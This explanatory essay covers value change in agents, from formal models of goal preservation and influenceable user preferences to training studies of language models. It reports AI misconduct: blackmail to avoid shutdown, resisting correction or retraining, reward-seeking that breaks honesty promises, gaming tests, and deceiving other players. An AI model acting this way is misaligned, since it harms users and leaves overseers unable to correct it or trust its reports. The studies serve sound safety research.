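A computer searches for the best φ and a second table that translates in the other direction. The best pair lets each model replace the other most accurately when predicting where actions lead and what the sensor readings will be.

De Blanc tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one, which has a utility of 1 while the others have 0. It can move left or right, and its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that there are five squares. The best of ten searches gave the translation below. The last column is an added example that applies the same translation to an agent whose goal was to stand on the old square 2.

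| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility (goal: right end) | Utility (goal: old square 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The translation works well there. For example, new square 4 corresponds to old square 3. In the old model, moving right from old square 3 leads to old square 4, which translates back into new square 5, where the agent actually ends up.

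The translation is inaccurate in the middle of the corridor. A move to the right from new square 3 leads to square 4, but going through the old model gives a probability of about 0.36 for square 4, 0.50 for square 5 and 0.14 for staying put. An agent with a goal about the middle would therefore end up with a blurred version of it, as the last column shows.

A close match can also miss a difference that somebody cares about, because the method compares only how states behave, and de Blanc requires it to ignore their labels. The farmer, for example, learned that the boy he had raised was not his biological child. The boy does everything the farmer expected of his son, whereas a biological son the farmer has never met would match almost none of those expectations, so a structural match would leave the boy the farm. That may well be the right result, but the method ignores why the farmer wanted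 a son to inherit. If he cared about the bloodline, the result is wrong by his own standards.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and the search becomes impractical for large ones. It also favours the earlier standpoint, because it still uses the old goal to determine what is worth having and takes only information from the new model.

### A machine that can rewrite its own goal

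A machine that can edit its own code could replace its goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would try to preserve its goal, for much the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem and showed that the argument holds only for machines built in a certain way.

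At each step in their model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1.

Here is the choice with invented numbers. Suppose that each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth

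1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

If the program goes on playing properly, it will earn an average of 0.6 per move, which is worth 6. If it makes the change, it will stop caring about chess and earn 0.1 per move, which is worth 1 by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues compare three designs:

| Design | Values that score the future | Behaviour it expects after a change | Score for keeping its goal | Score for changing it |
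|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have at each moment | Unchanged | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | Unchanged | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present ones | That of its changed self | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might change its goal or damage its own circuits by accident. The realistic agent refuses. By the theorem, if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every later version of itself will act just as well by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

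The proof assumes that the agent can make any change at any step, knows exactly what each change would do, and always finds the best plan. It also assumes that the utility function scores only what happens in the world, that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has changed its own code, and that nobody else can edit the agent. A prospective parent doesn't meet these conditions, since she can't foresee exactly how a child would change her. Nor do today's language models, whose developers have to measure what training has done to them. The theorem also doesn't rule out another kind of cheating, since an agent that keeps its goal might still hack the chess program so that it reports wins.

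Everitt and colleagues assume the earlier standpoint by measuring an agent's performance by its initial utility function. An agent that maximises this function is therefore bound to perform well, which they themselves call "nearly tautological". Engineers can still use the theorem to identify which designs will keep a goal stable, but it gives no reason to think that the goal deserves to be kept.

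Stability can be harmful if the goal is wrong. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers meant it to learn better values over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, because adopting the later values would be a loss by the standard of its first ones.

The hedonistic agent makes the later standpoint look worse than it is. It can pick its later values from every possible utility function, so it picks the one that is easiest to satisfy, whereas parents can't decide to be delighted by everything. Still, the example shows that a person who could choose her later values freely should not simply choose the ones that would leave her most content.

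### An assistant whose user changes

Most methods of making AI systems do what people want assume that each person has fixed preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's ratings of an assistant's actions can change, partly because of those actions. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best by every set of values the person could come to have.

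Their main example is Bob. At each step, an AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. Before he is converted, Bob rates each push towards conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he rates a push at 100 and being left alone at −100. He rates each step by the values he has when it begins, so the totals are:

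| Number of steps | Push every time | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 200 = 100 | 30 |
| 10 | −100 + 900 = 800 | 100 |

A system that adds up Bob's momentary ratings should convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases where the change is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the person's average rating could be higher afterwards than it could ever be without it. They think recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks come close to adding up momentary ratings, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

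Adding up Bob's ratings also assumes that they are on the same scale before and after his conversion. Pettigrew faced the same problem with Aneri. If we divide Bob's later ratings by 2, converting him wins from the fourth step instead of the third. If we divide them by 20, each later push scores 5, less than the 10 he gives to being left alone, so converting him never wins.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial values makes the system preserve those values, whatever they are. This protects him if he starts out unconverted, because ten pushes score a total of −1,000 and ten steps of being left alone score 100. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, ten pushes score 1,000 and ten steps of being left alone score −1,000, so the system keeps supplying him with conspiracy theories. If he lost interest for some other reason, the system would push him back, even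 though by then he would object.

Judging outcomes by a person's initial values can even lead a system to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* about a man they call Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he was a poet, he would dislike the life and rate each step of it at −10. If the assistant scores outcomes by his original ambition, it should turn him into a poet and keep him one, however miserable he is.

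### Eight rules and four test cases

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules that an assistant could follow. Two more of their examples help distinguish the rules. In one, a user enjoys clickbait at first but then loses trust in the recommendations and gets less out of them. In the other, Diana is tired and lying on the couch with her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

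The table shows what each rule recommends if Bob starts unconverted, Diana starts tired, and the system that recommends news or clickbait plans at most two steps ahead.

| What the rule maximises | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of momentary ratings | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait on the last step | Nudge her |
| Ratings by the person's final values | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | News | Nudge her |
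| Ratings by the person's initial values | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Ratings by the values the person would have had without the assistant | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| The sum of momentary ratings, without altering how the person's values develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |
| The next rating only | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
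| Ratings by one set of values that the designers pick | Depends on the values | Depends on the values | Depends on the values | Depends on the values |
| Improvements on doing nothing by every set of values the person could have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |

Using final values, which is meant to capture the wisdom of hindsight, gives the assistant a reason to produce a final self who is easy to please. This is why it converts Bob. It also encourages Derek until just before the end and then stops, presumably so that his old ambition is back when he gives the final verdict. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in the usual way of training language models on human ratings, because people rate an answer after reading it and a flattering answer can win them over.

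Using the values that a person would have had without the assistant allows for natural growth. But Derek would have kept his ambition, so under this rule too, the assistant makes him a poet. An assistant that looks only one step ahead can't plan a long campaign of persuasion, but it chooses clickbait because the loss of trust comes later. Picking one set of values in advance works if the designers pick well, but the rule was supposed to determine which values to pick.

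The two rules that avoid every obvious harm in the table do so by never letting the assistant change anyone. An assistant that followed either rule would be a poor trainer for Diana, and a poor teacher or therapist for anyone. The rule that requires an improvement by every set of values sometimes permits a change, but it may still overlook a harm. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant could make him anxious enough to aim for three, so that he drinks two. The rule allows this because drinking more is better by every set of values Charlie could have. But his rating at the time falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still short of his new target.

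The cases of Bob and Diana raise a deeper problem because their numbers are the same. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, and after exercising she rates them at 100 and −100. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the ratings and how they change can recommend both. Anyone who wants both results has to add something else, such as the judgment that exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories are not. Pettigrew's weights have the same problem if they depend only on the numbers.

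Someone could object that the numbers leave out whatever makes the two cases different, and that a complete description of Bob's values would include how he feels about being manipulated. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but doubt that designers could ever collect everything relevant. The objection also supports the main point, because deciding what a complete description must include already requires a judgment about values.

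### Roles, rapid updating and later endorsement

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should be aligned with the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. Everyone concerned would negotiate these standards. This could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, because a trainer's job includes urging tired clients to get up, while a news service's job doesn't include converting readers to conspiracy theories. It helps less with Derek's case, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a good assistant should serve his ambition or his happiness. The negotiators will also bring their own values.

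Two proposals that appeared online in July 2026 take different approaches. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry that assistants will tie people to their old values while society changes around them. In the simplest version of their model, V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that currently work best in society. At each step:

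change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is how quickly the person learns from society, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. If E keeps moving by a distance v at each step, the person eventually trails behind it by

v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

With the researchers' usual settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), the person trails by 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's influence. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the person's lag to 0.048, so an assistant that updates quickly does little to hold the person back. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest weakening the assistant's influence whenever a person has fallen far behind.

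This assistant would not try to convert Bob, because in the model it only pulls people towards values they have recently held. But if his friends converted him, an assistant that updated quickly would soon help him find conspiracy theories, while one that updated more slowly would slow the change. If most of society had turned to conspiracy theories, Bob's conversion would even count in the model as a successful adaptation. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish adaptive changes from harmful ones, and that a stronger tie to old values could protect people if society were abandoning human rights.

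Rapid updating would suit Derek better than loyalty to his initial values. The assistant would help him become a poet, then stop encouraging him soon after detecting that he hated it. But if his ambition returned, the assistant would start encouraging him again, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment may cause oscillations. The assistant would also not nudge Diana when she was tired on the couch.

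Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would let an assistant pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits. It must not set the person's short-term wants against their deeper values. Looking back with their final values, the person must endorse what happened. The assistant must not move their values too far from where some baseline would have taken them, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

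The test of later endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because he will endorse the outcome whether the system converts him or leaves him alone. He is like Deborah, who will love whichever child she has. Derek's problem is like Cheragh's. As a poet he would wish he had never started, but if the assistant leaves him alone, he will still have his ambition and may wish the assistant had pushed him. Both options could then fail the test, and the result would depend on how much dissatisfaction the designers tolerate.

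Other limits protect Bob better. Conspiracy theories are usually false, so converting him would make his beliefs less accurate. It would also move his values far from the baseline. Kanwal and Tran describe part of the limit on value change as a cap on its speed, but their formula caps a person's distance from the baseline at any moment. A gradual conversion, like the cult recruit's, would therefore break the limit too.

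The choice of baseline can also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Kanwal and Tran say that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If Diana's baseline is a human trainer, who would also nudge her, the AI trainer hardly moves her away from it. If Bob's baseline is an ordinary news service, conspiracy theories move him far from it. But if designers used a persuasive conspiracy theorist as Bob's baseline, the theories would hardly move him from it, and nothing in the formula would show that the baseline was wrong. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the size of the limit open, and say that such choices reflect moral commitments as well as facts.

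## Training studies of language models whose values change

The inventors of Bob, Derek and Diana chose their ratings, but a language model's developers train it on text and examples and then have to find out what values it has. Unlike with parents or police trainees, however, researchers can randomly assign different training to copies of a model, keep a copy from before the change, and ask the original and changed copies the same questions.

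### What counts as a value in a language model

In these studies, a language model's values are stable patterns in its choices and in the priorities it states. Words such as "prefer" and "endorse" describe what the model writes and does. It is an open question whether there is anything it is like to be a model, and therefore whether a model could have a transformative experience in Paul's sense.

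*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured the positions that several models stated at many points in their training. Each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, five times each, and another model, GPT-4o, classed the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Other researchers measure choices instead, for example by giving a model money to share in a game or a chance to blackmail someone in a fictional office. The two methods sometimes give conflicting results.

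### Values at successive stages of training

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict huge amounts of text. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, and in preference training it learns to favour the better of two answers.

Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning had the largest effect on a model's values. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on real conversations with a chatbot, the share of its answers about immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Fine-tuning the same model on a dataset of everyday tasks instead made it more supportive of immigration. Developers normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

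Preference training usually changed less, though one method raised supportive answers about climate change by 27 points. The researchers think the effect is usually small because the better and worse answers in these datasets differ more in style than in stance. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one common method could strongly reinforce the stance that fine-tuning had set, but training towards the opposite stance moved the model only partway.

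How hard is it to undo such a change? Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They trained models on mixtures of the two sets of answers and then calculated the share of matching answers that were Democratic. A model that matched the Democrats on 120 questions and the Republicans on 40, for example, would score

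120 ÷ (120 + 40) = 0.75

When models answered without first reasoning, a modest majority in the training data became a larger majority in their answers to questions the training had covered. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every model back to about 0.5. A common form of preference training on a balanced mixture left models close to where they had started.

Models with similar scores could also differ in how easily further training changed them, depending on their earlier values. In one experiment, retraining on Republican answers flipped 28% of the Democratic answers in models that had leaned Democratic from the first stage, and 83% in models that had leaned Republican before leaning Democratic. With one fewer training stage, the figures were 26% and 37%.

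Conversation without retraining seems to change models much less. In Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, three models played 1,238 characters based on real respondents to the World Values Survey. The characters argued in pairs about topics such as the retirement age, and each model received summaries of its character's earlier discussions. By the stricter measure, 1.9% to 6.4% of the characters drifted from the values they had shown in their first two conversations. But more than half had never clearly expressed the values the researchers assigned to them. The low drift may therefore mainly reflect the stability of the models' own habits, and it is weak evidence that assigned values would last.

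### Small lessons with large effects

Training on a narrow task can change a model's conduct in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to coding requests, each containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model selected questions that weren't about code. 20% of its answers gave harmful advice or contained statements such as that AI should enslave humans, while none of the original model's answers did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure after the same training was about 50%.

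The same flawed code had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for it, for teaching, say. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. A developer who means to change one habit may change many others, and would miss this by checking only the intended one.

### Changing what a model believes about the world

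Researchers can also train a model on documents, such as articles and reports, that describe how things are but don't show the model how to answer. If its values then shift, the cause might be its new picture of the world.

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch, some with invented documents about AI making up about 1% of the text. They then offered each model a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful or disloyal one. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for one trained with documents about well-behaved AI systems and 51% for one trained with documents about badly behaved ones. The benefit of the good examples persisted after further training. But a model told that it is an AI assistant may be imitating the AI systems described in its training text, so this needn't be a case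 of new facts leading to new values.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained separate copies of one model on each of four versions of documents describing the people who use AI. The versions differed in whether users mostly wanted to help others, exploit others, advance themselves legitimately or just finish a task.

The copy trained on text about exploitative users saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, while the other copies did so in at most 2%. In one game, the model could send some of $10 to another player, who received three times the amount sent and could return part of it. This copy sent an average of $0.08 when the other player had a record of returning little, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return.

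Changed beliefs could explain all the results so far. Someone who expects people to cheat her will send them less money even if her values haven't changed. But this copy also gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did, and suspicion alone should have made it give less. In another game, five players shared a lake and had to avoid overfishing it. Each of 15 groups included one copy that had read about exploitative users. In every group, that copy privately planned to mislead the other players, and no group's fish lasted the full 12 months. When the copy had read about helpful users instead, the fish lasted in 14 of 15 groups.

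These results go beyond distrust, and documents about badly behaved AI didn't reproduce the pattern. However, the model was trained on many descriptions of people exploiting each other, and it may have learned to act that way from them.

A new belief can also change a model's behavior a great deal while its aim stays the same. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on documents about what its grader (the automated process that scores its work) rewards. They then gave the model a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version seems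 to have had a fairly steady aim of pleasing the grader, and the documents changed its view of how to do that, as when a person finds a better means to an old end.

None of these studies clearly shows that a model's values changed because its beliefs about the world did. Kumar and colleagues come closest, but training on documents changes the model directly, so the same text could produce the new belief and the new behaviour independently. A better test would use documents that state a fact relevant to one of the model's priorities but don't describe anyone's behaviour. The studies also don't test an ontological crisis.

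### Training that carried over, and training that did not

Anthropic found that some of its Claude models would blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of preventing this and similar misconduct.

The first training examples closely resembled the test. In them, an AI system had a chance to do something unethical and didn't take it. Training on about 30 million tokens of these examples (a token is a word or part of one) reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the system refused, misconduct fell to about 3%. But training close to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits of other situations. After such training, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor.

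In another set of examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Training on these examples worked as well with only 3 million tokens, and the improvement did carry over to the audit. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic had written for Claude, combined with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from such documents also lasted through later training.

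The researchers conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour often works better than showing the behaviour alone. Their results fit this conclusion, though the advice was also of higher quality. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the principles better, the misconduct rate was 19%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on documents can also affect what it learns from later fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which principles the earlier documents described.

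### Whose standpoint developers follow

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants Claude to think and act. It uses "good values" to mean "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with practical wisdom, rather than a fixed list of correct values. But it puts safety ahead of ethics when the two seem to conflict. Safety includes not undermining the company's legitimate decisions to correct, retrain or shut down Claude. Claude may object, but it may not resist by illegitimate means such as deception or sabotage.

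So the developers have the final say, acting on the values they hold at the time, rather than the model before or after retraining. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given Claude mistaken values that neither Claude nor the company has noticed, in which case Claude's own judgment would be a poor safeguard. In the self-modification theorem, by contrast, an ideal agent protects the goal it started with. Giving developers the final say also addresses a practical worry, because some models have acted to keep their current values when told they would be retrained.

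Anthropic hopes that Claude will agree with the constitution, but it doesn't treat Claude's approval as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it shapes Claude's opinion of it.

### What a retrained model's approval is worth

A model might object to retraining beforehand and approve of it afterward whether or not its values improved, so this pattern doesn't show which changes are improvements. If a developer wants to retrain the model that learned to write insecure code and it objects, it is defending a flaw, and nobody would let it veto the correction. A well-behaved model may also object to being turned into one that writes insecure code, and it would be right. The earlier model's view isn't more authentic because it came first, since training produced that view too.

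Anthropic gave four models the full text of Claude's constitution and asked each of them 25 times whether they endorsed it, according to a website also called *Claude's Constitution*. Claude Mythos Preview said yes every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%. In one answer, a model said that the values felt "like mine rather than like a costume I'm wearing". Higher approval could mean that the training worked better, but it could also mean that the newer model is more willing to say yes. Like the meditators who were certain of their insight, the model is judging the change in its values after that change has already shaped its judgment.

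A model can also endorse values that it doesn't act on. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about a charter for choosing trading ships fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the fairest choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the decisions (2%) replaced by ones that put profit first, and this version followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as the first version did, so a developer could hardly tell from the endorsements which version she had.

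Models that learn to cheat on coding tests often begin to misbehave in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by training a model on some 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than models that had never read the documents.

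A model's approval of its new values is sometimes informative. Among the models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about the constitution, those whose answers to open questions fit the constitution better blackmailed less often. But even these models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. Developers should therefore check, for each kind of training, whether approval is associated with good conduct before relying on it.

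### Judging from outside

People can test a model on the same tasks before and after retraining, and the retraining doesn't shape their judgment. They can also go back to the old copy if the new one turns out worse. Developers therefore have less need to rely on what the retrained model says than a prospective parent has to rely on what people who have had children say.

But a model can learn what its graders reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that aims to please graders may do very well in tests and badly when nobody is checking. Some versions they examined recognised that a choice between users and the grader was a test, and chose accordingly. Training on examples close to a test makes the problem worse, because a good score is then weaker evidence of behaviour elsewhere.

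The judges also bring their own values and mistakes. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with the scoring system Anthropic then used, and got worse results because the system was a poor judge of these situations. Many of the judges are other language models, whose values also come from training. Some tests are scored from the developers' standpoint. In one question from Tice and colleagues' test, a model is asked how it would design its successor. Faithfully passing on the developers' goals counts as aligned, and preserving the model's own values counts as misaligned. That rule is sensible while nobody can verify a model's values, but a bad score on this question is no evidence that the model's values were wrong.

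A model that always accepts correction will also accept it from bad developers. Anthropic's rule covers only legitimate correction, so someone has to decide which corrections are legitimate, and the company has an interest in that decision. If a model's interests matter morally, overruling it might also wrong the model.

These are good reasons to have several independent judges, but not to give the model a veto, because a veto would protect its flaws as well as its virtues. The model's objections can still be useful. If the earlier model predicts that retraining will make its successor deceive users, the developer can test both versions for deception and keep the old one if the prediction is correct.
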